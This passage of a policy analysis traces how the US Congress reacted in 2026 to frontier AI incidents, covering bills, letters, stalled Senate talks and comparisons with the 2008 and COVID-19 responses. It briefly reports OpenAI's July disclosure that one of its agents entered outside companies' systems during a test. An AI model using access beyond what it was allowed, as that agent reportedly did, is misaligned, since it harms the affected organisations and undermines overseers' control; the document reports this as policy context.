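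The effect of the April 2026 news about Claude Mythos is harder to test. Steptoe's August list of federal AI bills includes five that clearly concern catastrophic risk. Members of Congress introduced one in 2025 and four after the Mythos news. But three of those four came in the second half of July, after further incidents, so only one bill came after the Mythos news and before those incidents.

On 13 May, 35 House members sent the national cyber director a letter in response to Mythos. President Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June, probably in response to the same news rather than to the letter. He had planned to sign it on 21 May, only eight days after the letter, so his staff must have already been drafting it when the members wrote.

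### July and August 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had entered outside companies' systems during a test. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list 34 technology bills that members introduced that month, counting paired House and Senate versions once. Three of these are among the five clear bills on catastrophic risk, and the disclosure appears to have had a dramatic effect on them:

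| Period | Clear bills on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| 1–20 July | 0 |
| 21–31 July | 3 |

The disclosure probably brought the three bills more notice, but it can't have caused all of them and may have caused none. Mark Warner introduced his bill on the day of the disclosure, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had their draft ready in early June. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, which is very little time to write a bill and find a cosponsor from the other party. Members also tend to introduce bills just before the August break. A count based on the dates of first drafts would avoid attributing earlier bills to the disclosure, if sponsors were willing to supply those dates.

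The bills do show that some lawmakers were ahead of the industry's staff. All three came before the letter "Pacing the Frontier" or within days of it, so their sponsors had not been waiting for it.

A clearer response came on 10 August, when Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies "immediately". They cited OpenAI's disclosure and a similar one from Anthropic on 30 July, and warned that such incidents could lead to "a much larger catastrophe". They also raised the loss of millions of jobs, so the letter covers both level 2 and level 3. All 19 signers were Democrats, so none belonged to the majority that decides which hearings take place. Eighteen were voting members, or 4% of the House, and the other, Eleanor Holmes Norton, is a delegate without a vote on the House floor.

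In an event test, a researcher can treat the letter as either a response or an event. As a response to the July incidents, it shows that they alarmed a small group of members. To treat it as an event, the researcher would count hearings with company heads before and after 10 August. But any later hearings might be due to the incidents or to the September appeal, so the test could hardly isolate the letter's effect.

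### The September appeal

The company heads made their appeal on Saturday 12 September. Congress was busy with AI in the following days, but much of that work had begun earlier.

| Action in Congress | When it began | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | By July | At a standstill on 29 September |
| Bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | 2025 | No date for a vote in mid-September |
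| Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | The week before the appeal | 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October |
| Bernie Sanders's closed briefing for senators | Plans public before the appeal | Due on 16 September |
| John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Plans public by 15 September | Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September |

LaCasse described the investigation and the briefing in an article on the events of the week before the appeal. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and OpenAI's email to congressional offices also came that week. The appeal came two days before the Senate returned from a five-week break, when activity would have risen anyway. With so many causes within a few days, counting can't show how much the company heads added. The dates support, at most, the conclusion that their appeal strengthened a reaction that was already under way.

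#### The Senate talks

The bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had the best prospects. Thune was majority leader and Cruz chaired the committee, so they controlled the two places where a bill most often gets stuck. On 10 September, Gold reported that the three might introduce it the following week. Thune and Klobuchar discussed it by phone on the night of the appeal. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune hoped to reintroduce the bill soon. He favoured guardrails for frontier models with a "light touch" and complained about people who always imagine the worst case.

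The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws.

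That exchange of federal powers for state ones divided the people who wanted a law. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other organisations in a letter to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). They wrote that the summer's incidents required a strong response, and that the government should set binding standards rather than leave this to the companies. They also opposed giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The incidents had therefore made these groups more eager for a law, but also less willing to accept a weak one.

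By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could vote only in the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own framework, based on six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). None of the three main frontier proposals before Congress in early December had Thune, Cruz or Klobuchar as a named sponsor, and none was law.

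#### Kennedy's shutdown bill

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to avoid negotiations. His bill would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The companies, not the government, would have decided when to shut a model down. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects.

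Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he feared that the requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further. According to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor.

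A headline that "the Senate" blocked the bill overstates what happened, since a single senator can defeat such a request. The title of Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, is more exact. The episode doesn't show how the other 98 senators would have voted. Kennedy's account of his own party is more informative. He said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act, and he had told Everett and Gold (2026), for *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the midterms would be impossible. Paul opposed a law on superintelligence but still gave the subject some attention by proposing a committee on it.

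### Which arena moves first

The order of events in 2026 raises the more general question of whether politicians follow a debate that others start. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied this in Sweden, where political parties have traditionally led public opinion. They searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, of which 74 were really about AI. Three academics divided these up and judged whether each piece's main argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, or a long-term risk, defined as a hypothetical or existential threat.

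| Authors | Pieces | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 31 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 15 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Politicians | 14 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Industry and academics together | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The published rows don't all add up, so small differences between the groups are unreliable. The contrast for politicians is too large for such errors to explain. Only three of their 14 pieces were about any risk, compared with well over half of everyone else's. None of the 14 was about long-term risk, though with so few pieces that could be chance. Few academics wrote about long-term risk either, and none of those who did were computer scientists. One mathematician wrote four of the academics' pieces on it.

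Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics lead the Swedish debate. Their evidence shows that academics wrote more about AI and more about its risks, which is not the same as showing that politicians followed them. The study covers newspapers only, and a politician who is quiet on the opinion pages may be active in parliament. To find out which arena moves first, a researcher would need monthly counts from both and would estimate something like this:

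speeches this month = *a* + *b* × speeches last month + *c* × opinion pieces last month

If *c* is clearly above zero, opinion pieces help to predict speeches even after allowing for how much members were already talking about AI. The researcher would then swap the two series to see whether speeches also predict opinion pieces. Seventy-four pieces over more than two decades are far too few for this test, but a search of American newspapers and the Congressional Record would supply enough. Even a clear result could be misleading, because newspapers publish every day and parliaments have recesses. If ChatGPT set off both debates, opinion pieces would appear before speeches even if they had no influence on legislators.

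Politicians may also say little about AI risk because another institution is handling it. AlphaGalileo's *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence* describes a doctoral thesis by Malmborg, at the University of Agder, on political documents and debates in the EU and four Nordic countries from before ChatGPT's release. Malmborg found that almost no politicians asked critical questions. Politicians treated AI as inevitable and left control of it to the market and EU regulation.

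The EU was well ahead of the US when ChatGPT came out. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act more than a year and a half earlier, in April 2021, and negotiators were still working on the text, so they could add rules for general-purpose models. Congress had no such bill. ChatGPT's release therefore helped to produce binding rules in the EU and hearings and private forums in the US, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

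### Why attention can rise without a law

By September 2026 Congress had proposals to choose from, so a shortage of ideas can no longer explain the lack of a law. The obstacles were in what Kingdon called the political stream, and they differed between the House and the Senate.

In the House, the Speaker and the majority's other leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor, and committee chairs decide which ones get a hearing. Johnson said "we may need to do something" about AI, but he pointed to existing guardrails and corporate responsibility, according to Kight and colleagues. He also told reporters that Congress was not the expert on AI, and said on a podcast that he had never used a chatbot. The Associated Press reported that he mostly deferred to the White House, and the president was claiming sole authority over AI. Members can force a bill onto the floor without their leaders'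 support if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. The May letter on Mythos had 35 signatures and the August letter had 19, far fewer than a petition would need.

The White House can also affect who testifies. Lau and colleagues report that in July it brokered a deal that let Meta and Google send lower-ranking executives instead of their chief executives to a Senate hearing on children's online safety. Although that hearing was not about catastrophe, members who want the heads of AI companies to testify under oath may have to overcome resistance from the administration as well as from a committee chair.

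The Senate doesn't fit this account. Majority Leader Thune and Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, were both trying to pass a bill, but it stalled. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the two senators needed Democratic votes, and the Democrats' doubts about self-policing were about the bill's content. Gatekeepers aren't to blame for that disagreement, because it would remain without them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) points to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition as obstacles.

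The calendar made both problems worse. In mid-September, seven weeks before the election, Kight and colleagues found no sign that House leaders would keep members in Washington beyond that week. Even Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, doubted that extra weeks would make the difference. The House still planned to use some of its limited floor time that week on a bill to protect households from higher power bills caused by data centres. A short calendar therefore doesn't rule out votes on AI, but it favours issues where members already agree and voters already notice a cost.

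Committees show the same preference. Lau and colleagues list three technology bills that advanced in July. One passed its committee by 24 votes to 0, another by 40 to 0, and the third on a voice vote. None was among the five bills clearly about catastrophic risk. Contested provisions have a better chance inside a large bill that Congress has to pass anyway. The House's version of the annual defence bill, which passed by only 216 votes to 212, contained an AI incident reporting programme for the Pentagon, with protection for whistleblowers.

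Earlier technology bills show that even broad support may not be enough to pass a law. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it and it lapsed. Two years later, parents who had lost children to online harms were asking the Senate Commerce Committee to take up a new version and keep its duty of care and its protection for state laws. Both issues also came up in the AI talks. Nearly everyone in Congress knows about the dangers children face online, and voters care about them. If that bill can stall for years, the lack of a frontier AI law is not by itself evidence that Congress considers catastrophic risk unimportant.

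The Democrats' victory in November removes some of these obstacles. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI that could compel testimony, according to LaCasse. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, this is an attempt to move the issue to a new venue. Democrats on the committees that now share the subject may resist it. In the Senate, the 56 Democrats would still need at least four Republicans to end debate. Overriding a veto would take more votes from both parties, because it requires 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives, of whom 259 are Democrats now.

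### The comparison with 2008 and COVID-19

The Associated Press notes that Congress and the White House acted quickly in the financial crisis and the pandemic, though the two parties shared power both times. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Two weeks later the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system by 228 votes to 205, and the stock market fell about 7% that day. On 3 October the House approved a revised version, and President George W. Bush signed it within hours. The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The Senate approved about $2 trillion in relief by 96 votes to 0 on 25 March, and President Donald Trump signed it two days later.

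| Event | Law | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman's failure, 15 September 2008 | Financial rescue | 18 days |
| Pandemic declared, 11 March 2020 | COVID-19 relief | 16 days |
| Lehman's failure, 15 September 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act | 22 months |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | No frontier AI law by 5 December | More than 4 months |

In both crises, members could see the damage in their own districts, in lost savings and closed businesses. The change in the House between 29 September and 3 October 2008 suggests that this damage moved members more than warnings did, because they had heard the warnings before the first vote and the market fell after it. Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The AI incidents of 2026 affected a small number of organisations, and most voters noticed nothing.

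Both presidents also wanted the emergency laws, whereas Trump opposed new limits on AI. Those laws mainly handed out money, which creates fewer opponents than regulation. The Dodd–Frank Act, which tightened the rules for banks, is a closer parallel to a frontier AI law. Congress passed it 22 months after the damage became clear, and only after an election had brought in a new president and larger Democratic majorities. At the same pace, a law prompted by OpenAI's disclosure would pass in May 2028.
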